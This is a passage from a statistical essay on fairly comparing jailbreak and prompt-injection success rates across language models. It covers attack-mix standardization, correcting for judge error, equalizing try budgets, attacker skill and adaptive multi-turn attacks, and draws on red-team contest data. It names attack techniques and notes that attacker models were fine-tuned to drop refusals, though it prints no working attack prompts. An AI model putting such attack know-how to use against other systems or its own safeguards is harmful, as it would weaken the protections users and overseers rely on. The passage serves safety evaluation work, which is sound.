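| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |

The order of these three detectors is exactly reversed. Within each phase they all faced the same attacks, so this isn't an artefact of unequal mixes. Some detectors are better against one set of attacks and some against the other, and their overall ranking depends on how much weight each set receives. In a combined test, TaskTracker with Phi-4 would beat the language model only if second-phase attacks made up more than about 77% of the total. (The organisers rewrote the language model's instructions between the phases, which complicates its comparison, but the two versions of TaskTracker also change places.)

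New attacks don't always change which model ranks as safer. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark built from fixed templates, GPT-4o failed 20% of the time and SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed less than 5% of the time. In a replay of attacks from the email challenge, GPT-4o failed 58% of the time and SecAlign 32%.

Contest rules can steer attackers towards particular models. In an earlier contest, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), participants chose among three models and ten challenges of varying difficulty. Successes against ChatGPT earned double points because it had been the hardest target in early tests, and there was a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using FlanT5-XXL. Participants sent about 277,000 prompts to ChatGPT, 228,000 to FlanT5 and only 56,000 to GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was the default.

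The crude success rates were 7.2% for ChatGPT, 7.4% for GPT-3 and 8.5% for FlanT5. The difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 is small enough to be chance, which is odd if ChatGPT was the harder target. The double points may have drawn people to ChatGPT on different challenges from those they tried on GPT-3, or may have drawn more skilled participants to ChatGPT. The early tests may also have been misleading. Comparing the models within each challenge would help to decide between these explanations.

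Red teams have long attacked some models more often than others. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attacks, with on the order of 1,000 on most types of model and 10,000 on one, because the researchers wanted extra training data from it. Unequal numbers alone don't bias a success rate, but an evaluator would want to know whether the extra attacks were of the same kind as the rest.

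### Proven misranking and the risk of it

No published red-team exercise appears to show a full reversal, in which one model is safer against every attack type but worse overall. The detectors' ranking changed in the email challenge because each had different strengths, and Gemini and Qwen3 VL swapped ranks in a test that used different attacks in a different way. An unequal attack mix did not make the safer system look worse in either case.

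The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that misranking is rare, because few people have the data to look for one. The Arena's organisers gave their full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave AI companies the attacks on their own models. Outsiders could check the email challenge, whose public log labels many of the attacks as direct instructions, obfuscation or social engineering, but it had only two target models. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes another public log, with 137,063 chats from a contest in which participants attacked one another's defences.

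There is much better evidence that the conditions for misranking are common. Models in the same contest faced different scenarios, some entered late, and success rates differed almost fivefold between direct and indirect attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on such apples-to-oranges comparisons. A ranking based on them may still be correct. Claude Opus 4.5 is almost certainly harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever the mix. For models whose crude rates differ by a factor of two or less, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order remains uncertain until someone compares them on the same mix of attacks.

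## Checking that success means the same thing for every model

Giving two models the same attack mix doesn't make their success rates comparable if evaluators counted successes differently for each. Standardization averages the type-specific rates, so any error in those rates carries over into the result. With the average of their two attack mixes as the standard, Models A and B have rates of 15.4% and 20.3%, which correctly rank A as safer. Now suppose the judge wrongly counts 10% of A's harmless responses as successful jailbreaks and makes no mistakes on B's. A's type-specific rates rise from 1%, 10% and 40% to 10.9%, 19% and 46%, and its standardized rate rises to 23.9%. The safer model looks worse again, even though the attack mixes are identical. An evaluator should therefore check how successes were counted before reweighting.

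### What a success rate estimates

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, called the estimand. To define the estimand, an evaluator has to specify success criteria (which responses count as misbehaviour), a distribution of goals (which harmful requests matter, and how much each counts) and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and the model's settings. The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding, from the results of single tries, whether the attack succeeded on a goal.

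Two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first requirement is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival among patients who took a new drug with three-year survival among those who didn't would be a poor way to judge the drug, however large the trial. The second requirement is measurement validity, meaning that each recorded rate accurately estimates its estimand. Applying the same procedure to both models doesn't guarantee validity, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

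The goals can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "political activities" requests from a large jailbreak study with the OpenAI usage policy the study relied on. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a higher attack success rate without being any less safe.

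Small changes in test conditions can change how models rank. When *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) moved the same attack text from a tool's output to the tool's description, 35 of 78 pairs of models changed order.

### How many tries each goal received

Suppose one try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and tries are independent. All $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

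$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 1%, this is 18% for 20 tries and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Its researchers compared their attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, with an older attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the older one. But their attack drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the older attack got only one response per goal. The first figure is therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while the second is the chance of success in a single try. A fairer test would have given the older attack 392 tries as well, using suffixes it had already produced during its search.

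The same mistake can reverse a ranking of models. If every plain request has the same 1% chance of getting a harmful response from Model A each time it is sent, and A's testers send each one up to 20 times and count any harmful response as a success, A's rate rises from 1% to about 18%, far above Model B's 2%.

That assumption matters because the formula applies to a single goal, not to a model's average rate. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of single tries. One has a 10% chance of failing on each try, whatever the goal, while the other always fails on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. After ten tries per goal, the first has failed at least once on about 65% of goals and the second still on only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in Llama 2. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, left the single-try success rate near 20% except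 at the highest settings. But it gave more goals a small chance of success, so the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 tries rose.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to convert between budgets. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries. If $R_n$ is the share of goals reached within $n$ tries,

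$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the exponent $\gamma$ comes from the observed successes on each goal. With $R_{100}$ = 40% and $\gamma$ = 0.3, for example, the predicted rate at 1,000 tries is about 70%. In their tests, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. However, $\gamma$ depends on the model, the attack, the judge and the set of goals, so an evaluator would have to estimate it separately for each model.

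### A shared budget of calls

Giving every model the same budget is usually simpler. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) provides a protocol for this. It counts calls to the target model, because every attack has to make them and anyone can count them. Each independently generated response is one call, even when a single request returns several. This includes refusals, blocked responses and responses from an attack's warm-up phase. Calls to the attacker's own helper models are counted separately.

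A goal counts as reached within a budget of $B$ calls if the judge accepts at least one of the first $B$ responses. The success rate at $B$ is the share of goals reached. He and colleagues recommend reporting this rate for every budget from one call up to the maximum. They also report the average number of calls used, which shows how quickly the successes came.

In a re-test of eleven attacks, which of two attacks looked stronger could depend on how many calls each was allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, after five calls, an attack that searches a tree of candidate prompts had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random small changes to the text. After 100 calls, the random attack was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

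The attack mix still matters when budgets are equal. With 100 calls per goal, the random attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o (54.5%) than against either of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models (71% and 92%), but the tree search succeeded more often against GPT-4o (85%) than against the gpt-oss models (22.5% and 58%).

The protocol doesn't account for prompt length or the work of writing templates by hand. It also doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks, which cause most of A's failures in the invented data. An evaluator has to decide whether a ten-message conversation counts as one attempt or ten calls, and apply the same rule to both models.

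If the logs contain every response in order, an evaluator can apply the same budget to every model afterwards by ignoring everything after call $B$. This is only approximate for human attackers, who might have used their early tries differently had they known the limit. If the logs contain only final outcomes, the evaluator usually can't repair the comparison.

### Successes that don't repeat

An evaluator can also count a jailbreak only if it works every time, rather than at least once. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (Qualcomm, May 2026) tested this with four attacks, five open-weight models and two judge models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

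Most of this instability came from the judge. A judge model running at a temperature above zero can classify the same response as harmful once and safe the next time. If a borderline response has a 50% chance of a harmful verdict each time, it will almost certainly get at least one harmful verdict in ten tries, but it will get ten only 0.1% of the time. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts made no difference. When they raised it to 1, one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%.

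The attacks ranked in the same order throughout, which suggests that applying one rule to everything does little harm to a ranking. The ranking of models may be less reliable, because the larger judge model gave lower rates than the smaller one, and the difference grew with the size of the model under attack, reaching 20 points for the largest. Some of these tests used only ten prompts, so the figures are rough.

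### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a model's true success rate is $a$, the expected observed rate is

$$r = \text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

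| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Second model | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses many successful jailbreaks in the first model's responses and counts many failed ones as successes in the second's. A published accuracy of 80% would not show this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to the request can also cause errors, since they may produce confused responses that a judge wrongly flags as harmful.

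If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, the ranking within an attack type stays the same, but the gap shrinks because each true difference is multiplied by TPR − FPR. False alarms matter most when true rates are low. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the true plain-request rates of 1% for A and 2% for B would be measured as 5.9% and 6.7%. B fails twice as often as A, but its observed rate is only about a seventh higher. If the FPR were 8% on A's responses but still 5% on B's, A's observed rate would be 8.8% and the ranking would reverse.

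False alarms also build up with repeated tries. If a model never misbehaves but the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each response, the model will seem to have failed on 64% of goals after 20 tries per goal, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that tries very large numbers of random variations had the highest success rate in one of its comparisons, but the lowest after accounting for false alarms.

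### Correcting a rate for judge error

Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives $r = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a$, and therefore

$$a=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the two models in the table, this gives (46 − 16)/60 and (60 − 30)/60, which both equal 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the response and the denominator is zero.

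To estimate the TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of responses, including some that the judge passed as safe. Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and the labellers agreed that only 1,437 were harmful. This gives the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not how many harmful responses it missed.

Precision also depends on the true rate, so it doesn't carry over from one model or attack type to another. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of about 15% when the true rate is 1%, and 92% when it is 40%.

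The TPR and FPR can vary too, so an evaluator needs a sample of human-labelled responses for each combination of model and attack type. Schwinn and colleagues tested one judge on a part of their data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. The judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The invented data has two models and three attack types, so the correction requires six labelled samples.

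*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting models' scores with one shared set of labels can make a comparison between them less accurate. The test used biology exam questions instead of jailbreaks, and a judge model decided whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 12B's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38).

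Using separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer but made the margin of error too wide to be useful. Fiedler got the right order with another method, which starts with the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them. That method still overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points. With a judge this poor, it probably makes sense to find a better one.

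Even a fairly good judge requires many labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged attempts, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people have labelled. More attempts shrink only the first term. For the first model in the table, 100 labels of each kind leave a 95% margin of about ±9 points, however many attempts there are. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. When the true rate is low, the FPR term usually dominates, so most of the labelling effort should go into harmless responses.

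The judge that Maple and colleagues used in the MLCommons benchmark shows how large the correction can be. It missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful, partly because its designers preferred false alarms to missed harms. At those rates, a model that gave no harmful responses would score about 38%. The correction would also more than double any sampling error, because TPR − FPR is only 0.457. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each model against a fixed reference under the same judge so that some of the shared error cancels. They acknowledge that the error may vary between models and attacks, so it may not cancel fully. If a model's observed rate were well below 37.9%, the formula would give a negative true rate, a sign that the published error rates don't apply to that model.

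### When the choice of judge reverses the ranking

An older result shows that differences between judges can be large enough to reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite success rates for one jailbreak method against two Claude models, scored by a rule-based judge and by a language model judge.

| | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based judge | 24% | 40% |
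| Model judge | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer than the other model under the rules and much less safe under the model judge. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are now useful only to illustrate the mechanism. They don't show which judge was right, because that would require human labels for both models.

The judges may even have been looking for different things. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges define a successful jailbreak differently. For example, the labellers in the study by Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. A judge that requires usable instructions would score the same response as a failed jailbreak.

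The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), attacks written in less widely used languages had the highest average success rate of any attack type under one judge (96.0%) and the lowest under another (2.7%).

The evaluator has to choose one definition of success and have people label responses according to it before applying the correction formula, because the formula can't resolve a disagreement about definitions. A vote among several judges can't replace this step. Schwinn and colleagues found harmful behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

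### What to match or correct before standardizing

- The definition of success must be the same for every model. If it wasn't, the evaluator can judge the stored responses again under one definition.
- The goals must be the same or drawn in the same way, without requests that a safe model could reasonably answer.
- The unit of counting and the number of tries per goal must match. With full logs, the evaluator can cut longer runs to the shortest budget.
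- The judge's temperature and the number of harmful verdicts required must match.
- The models' settings and the channel that delivers the attack must match, unless the comparison is meant to include those differences.
- The evaluator must correct the rates for judge error within each attack type, using human labels for each model. (Attacks of the same type can still differ in difficulty, which depends on how the evaluator defines the types.)

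## Sorting attacks into comparable types

Standardization compares models within attack types, so its result depends on how the evaluator defines those types. The invented data have three types: plain requests, role-play and multi-turn attacks. An evaluator could just as well sort a real log by requested harm, language or attacker, and each choice can give a different ranking of the models.

### What makes a good attack type

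Attack types are useful for standardization when their success rates differ and their shares of the attempts differ between models. If either condition fails, the mix part of Kitagawa's formula is zero. Sorting by such types does no harm, but it splits the data into smaller groups without improving the comparison. In Gray Swan's Arena, sorting by attack strategy would add little, because nearly all the strategies succeeded about equally often.

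The attacker also has to settle the type before the model responds, because anything that happens afterwards may depend on how well the model resisted. Each model needs enough attempts of every type to give a usable rate. Narrower types usually predict success better, but they contain fewer attempts.

Many attacks combine techniques, so the evaluator needs a rule for labelling them. Maple and colleagues use a taxonomy with four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms, and assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. The weighted-average formula needs a rule like this because it counts each attempt once. Labellers should see the attack but not the response, because otherwise they may label successful attacks differently from similar attacks that failed.

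### Comparing the candidates

The obvious way to sort attacks is by technique, which can strongly predict success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports tests of eight techniques on three fairly old open-weight models. Average success ranged from 2.7% for translation into less widely used languages to 52.7% for persuasion, under a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

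But a technique's name doesn't determine how strong an attack is. Against one of the models, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also cut its parallel searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change. A one-try attack and a 25-try attack therefore belong in different types even if they use the same technique.

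Harm category predicts success much better for plain requests than for jailbreaks. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the share of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. After jailbreak techniques had transformed the same requests, the range was only 14.78% to 22.66%. The judge's frequent mistakes on unusual responses may account for some of the narrowing. Still, it seems sensible to split plain requests by harm category and leave the other attack types whole, since the calculation doesn't require every attack type to be split.

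The individual request may matter more than its category. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which covers models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the specific prompt explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did. If two models faced some of the same goals, it is better to compare them on those goals than to match them by harm category.

The most convenient way to sort attacks is probably by the setting in which the agent works. Setting predicts success well, as shown by the large gap in success rates between direct and indirect attacks in the 2025 agent competition. The scenario determines the setting before anyone attacks, and the contest software can record it without human judgement.

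Language can affect models in opposite directions. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found, across ten languages, that English was the safest for open-source models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. Moving attempts out of English would therefore tend to raise the open models' crude rates and lower Sonnet's. Before using language as a type, the evaluator has to check the judge in each language. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A judge that looks for refusal phrases can count such a response as a successful jailbreak.

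Multi-turn attacks are not always stronger than single-turn ones. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, with three single-turn attacks. Crescendo did relatively well against the more robust models, but with the same number of queries it was weaker overall than two of the single-turn attacks. They attribute its original success to the high capability of GPT-4, the attacker model that ran it. An apparent effect of technique can therefore be due to the attacker's skill.

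### Attacker skill

Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect using language models as both attackers and targets. They fine-tuned 22 models to cooperate as attackers by removing their refusals, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

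They express the difference in capability as a gap in log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's test scores. The typical relation across targets was

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\big[\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)\big]-0.79$$

With equal scores, the attacker reaches about 31% of the goals. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, the predicted rate is about 7%. If those scores are swapped, it is about 72%. Two equally robust models could easily get very different success rates if one faced much better attackers.

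The formula can't replace testing the target model, because safety training also affects how hard a model is to break. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when fitting the typical relation.

Human attackers have no such score. An evaluator could instead judge their skill by their results in earlier contests, or have everyone attack the same practice model first. Their success rate in the exercise itself is not a suitable measure, because an attacker who happened to get a weak model would look skilled.

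### What a missing variable can do

The Danish economist Harald Westergaard showed in 1882 how much one missing variable can matter. He used records of 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 to study whether doctors died more often than other men. Keiding and Clayton reprint his figures. The expected deaths are the number that would have occurred if the doctors had died at the same rates as other men their age.

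| | Deaths | Expected from national rates | Expected from district rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Rural districts | 74 | 60 | 53 |
| Denmark | 341 | 301 | 392 |

Doctors died 13% more often than expected from national death rates (341/301 = 1.13), but 13% less often than expected from the rates in the districts where they lived (341/392 = 0.87). Both calculations adjust for age, but only the second accounts for doctors spending about 80% of those years in Copenhagen and the towns, where death rates were higher. An evaluator who adjusts for technique but not for attacker skill could make the same mistake and could not detect it from the adjusted figures.

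The ratio of 0.87 averages very different results. Doctors in Copenhagen had 0.69 times the expected deaths, while those in rural districts had 1.40 times. A single figure for a model can likewise hide an attack type that the model handles badly.

Westergaard advised subdividing until no disturbing cause remained. If there was no other proof of this, he thought it was safe to stop when further subdivision no longer changed the result. This seems less safe than he thought, because it tests only the variables someone has tried. Splitting the doctors into finer age groups would probably have left the ratio near 1.13, and an analyst who stopped there would have missed the effect of place.

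The rule also uses up data quickly. Eight techniques, eleven harms and two languages make 176 combinations, so 1,000 attempts would leave fewer than six in the average cell. With five attempts and a true success rate of 1%, the evaluator would see no successes 95% of the time. The result may then keep changing by chance with each subdivision. Maple and colleagues withheld their results for each model and hazard partly because they had only 24 requests per hazard. Merging small cells afterwards helps, but it is better to start with the variables that have large gaps in both shares and success rates, and to stop early.

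Westergaard also looked for groups in which rates varied no more than chance would produce, and an evaluator can run the same check. Suppose 20 people each make 50 multi-turn attempts on a model that fails 40% of the time. Chance alone would give their success rates a standard deviation of about 7 points. A standard deviation of 20 points would mean the type still mixes strong and weak attackers, or easy and hard goals. This mixture distorts a ranking only if it differs between models, so the evaluator would next check who attacked which model.

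### When the attack type depends on the model's answers

Adaptive attackers create the hardest problem. If they change technique or keep a conversation going because the model refused, adjusting for the technique or the number of turns can remove part of the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

Sociologists had terms for this by 1950. Keiding and Clayton describe how Patricia Kendall and Paul Lazarsfeld drew on wartime research on American soldiers to distinguish antecedent from intervening variables. An antecedent variable comes before the supposed cause. If an association disappears when the analyst compares people with the same value of that variable, the association was spurious. An intervening variable comes between cause and effect. If the association disappears when the analyst adjusts for it, the cause may still have its full effect, and the variable shows how that effect came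 about.

Suppose attackers try the same 1,000 goals on two new models, C and D. For each goal, on either model, they first send a plain request, and if the model refuses, they start a multi-turn attack.

| | Ended at the plain request | Went on to a multi-turn attack | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100 of 100 | 270 of 900 = 30% | 370 of 1,000 = 37% |
| Model D | 500 of 500 | 200 of 500 = 40% | 700 of 1,000 = 70% |

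Both models faced the same goals and the same plan, so the crude rates of 37% for C and 70% for D were already comparable. Suppose the evaluator still treats the two middle columns as attack types and standardizes to the average of the two mixes, with 30% of goals in the first column and 70% in the second. C's rate becomes 51% and D's 58%, so the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to 7. This adjustment removes the 26 points that arose because C refused far more of the plain requests, which is a large part of what makes it safer.

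The attackers' plan is an antecedent variable because it is set before the model responds, while the number of turns reached is an intervening variable because it depends partly on the model's responses. If one team planned to give up after a refusal and the other planned to continue, the evaluator should compare the models within each plan. "Multi-turn" is therefore a sound attack type when it describes the attackers' plan, but not when it describes how long the conversation lasted.

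Counting attempts instead of goals gives a fair comparison for plain requests, because every goal was tried as a plain request on both models. These requests succeeded 10% of the time on C and 50% on D. Multi-turn success rates are harder to compare because attackers tried 900 goals on C but only 500 on D, the ones it had refused. If those 500 were the harder goals, multi-turn attacks would have succeeded against D more than 40% of the time on the 900 goals tried on C.

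Automated attackers that shift towards whatever is working, like the *RedTWIZ* planner, raise the same difficulty. One attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* allows up to nine responses per goal but can stop as soon as a judge accepts one, so it tends to make more attempts against a robust model than against a weak one. The evaluator should classify that attack by the nine responses it allowed, not by the number it used.

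It isn't always clear which kind a variable is. In 1962 the sociologist Morris Rosenberg compared the self-esteem of Jewish, Catholic and Protestant high school students. Adjusting for their fathers' education, their social class and their grades halved the difference. Keiding and Clayton point out that religious background might affect self-esteem partly through these variables. If so, the halving doesn't show that half the difference was spurious.

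Evaluators can avoid most of this by recording the goal, setting, language, attacker, planned method and budget before the first message. With an existing log, they can keep only each attacker's first attempt at each goal on each model. The model's refusals of that goal can't have influenced the attacker's choice of technique for that attempt, although the attacker may have learned something from other goals. However, first attempts measure resistance only to attacks that nobody has yet adapted, and a model could resist those and still fail against a persistent attacker.

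### Grouping attacks by measured difficulty

An evaluator can also skip the labels and group attacks by how often they succeed. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, did this for ordinary test questions. They had language models rewrite the questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, and discarded versions that had lost the information needed to answer. The questions that survived could easily have been simpler than the original set. To correct for this, they averaged each original question's score across ten models and used a clustering algorithm to sort the questions into ten strata of similar difficulty. They then estimated model $j$'s overall score as

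$$\hat\theta_j=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\hat\theta_{jk}$$

where $\hat\theta_{jk}$ is the model's score on surviving questions in stratum $k$, and $n_k/n$ is that stratum's share of the original questions. Statisticians call this post-stratification. For jailbreaks, the evaluator would run the stored attacks on a panel of models and group them by the share of the panel they broke.

The models being compared may also define the strata, which makes the comparison circular. If only Model A received certain attacks, their measured difficulty is just A's own result. The attacks that succeeded would count as easy and the ones A refused as hard, so A would fail on all of the easy attacks and none of the hard ones, however safe it was. With ten models the problem is smaller, but one model's result can still move an attack's average by a tenth, which is the full width of a stratum if ten strata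 divide the scale evenly. Truong and colleagues mainly compared each model's scores before and after the rewriting, so the circularity probably mattered less to them than it would to someone ranking models.

The remedy is to measure difficulty on models that are not in the comparison. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, took this approach when they used responses from up to 192 models to shorten eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each prompt's properties on three quarters of the models and tested the shortened benchmarks on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. Their statistical model comes from educational testing. It gives the probability of a safe response as

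$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's safety, $b_j$ the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Because the formula treats safety and difficulty separately, it can put models on one scale even if they answered different prompts.

Such estimates need many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to half of their models, picked the 25 prompts that separated those models best, and fitted it again to the other half. On two of the benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, the prompts' estimated ability to separate models in the second fit was only 28% and 38% of what it was in the first. Penalizing extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An evaluator with five or ten models should expect rough difficulty scores, and a few broad strata would probably be more reliable than ten narrow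 ones.

A single scale of difficulty may not fit every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' benchmark results, while three explained 77%. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet they belonged to different factors. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the eight models gave unsafe responses more often to plain requests than to jailbreaks, the reverse of the usual pattern.

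Truong and colleagues calculated how similarly the different writing styles affected their models. The average correlation between models was 0.84 for questions about a text, 0.44 for programming tasks and 0.07 for common-sense questions. An evaluator can predict much of what will be difficult for a new model from other models' results when the correlation is 0.84, but almost nothing when it is 0.07. Evaluators can calculate the same correlation across attacks from the panel's results before deciding whether to use difficulty strata.

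### Bounds for difficulty that nobody recorded

Some differences in difficulty will remain unmeasured, but an evaluator can calculate how large they would have to be to change the ranking. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) provide a bound for this in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They tested it by using GPT-4.1's results on competition mathematics problems to predict its results on altered versions. Standard reweighting gave overly optimistic estimates, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic and not just its numbers.

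Most of the weighting methods detected almost no difference between the original problems and the logically altered ones, so reweighting corrected little. Similarly, two models whose recorded attack mixes look identical may have faced attacks of quite different difficulty.

Their bound on the error, adapted here to a standardized success rate, is

$$|\text{error}|\le \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

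The evaluator can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the log. $\sigma^2$ is the variation in outcomes that remains within attack types. $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, where an attempt's weight is its type's share of the reference mix divided by that type's share of the model's own mix. The other three quantities describe the hidden variable, so the evaluator has to make assumptions about them. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the hidden variable would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which $\nu^2$ would grow if the weights included the hidden variable. $\rho$, which is at most 1, measures how closely the variable's effects on outcomes match its effects on the weights.

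In the invented data, A's standardized rate was 15.4% and B's was 20.3%, using the average of their attack mixes as the standard. $\sigma\nu$ is about 0.44 for A and 0.33 for B. If A faced easier attacks than B within each type, A's true rate is higher than 15.4% and B's is lower than 20.3%. In the worst case, A's lead of 4.9 points disappears once $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ reaches about 0.064 for both models. A hidden variable could erase the lead if it explained 6.4% of the remaining variation and increased $\nu^2$ by 6.4%, and the two effects coincided perfectly.

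To judge whether such a variable is plausible, Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a known variable and calculating how strong it would have been. If the evaluator leaves out attack type, $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ comes to about 0.18 for A and 0.31 for B. Unrecorded difficulty could therefore erase A's lead if it were about a third as strong as attack type is for A and a fifth as strong as attack type is for B. The two teams of attackers could plausibly differ that much in skill, so the evaluator should find out who they were before declaring A safer.

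## Direct standardization: applying one attack mix to every model

The direct method takes each model's success rate on each attack type and averages those rates using the same weights for every model. The method grew out of a dispute about public health. In 1842 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick compared classes and districts by average age at death. Hanley (2002), in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics*, quotes averages ranging from 17 for labourers in Manchester to 52 for the gentry of Rutlandshire. But a district with many small children will have many early deaths, and so a low average, even if it is no less healthy than its neighbours.

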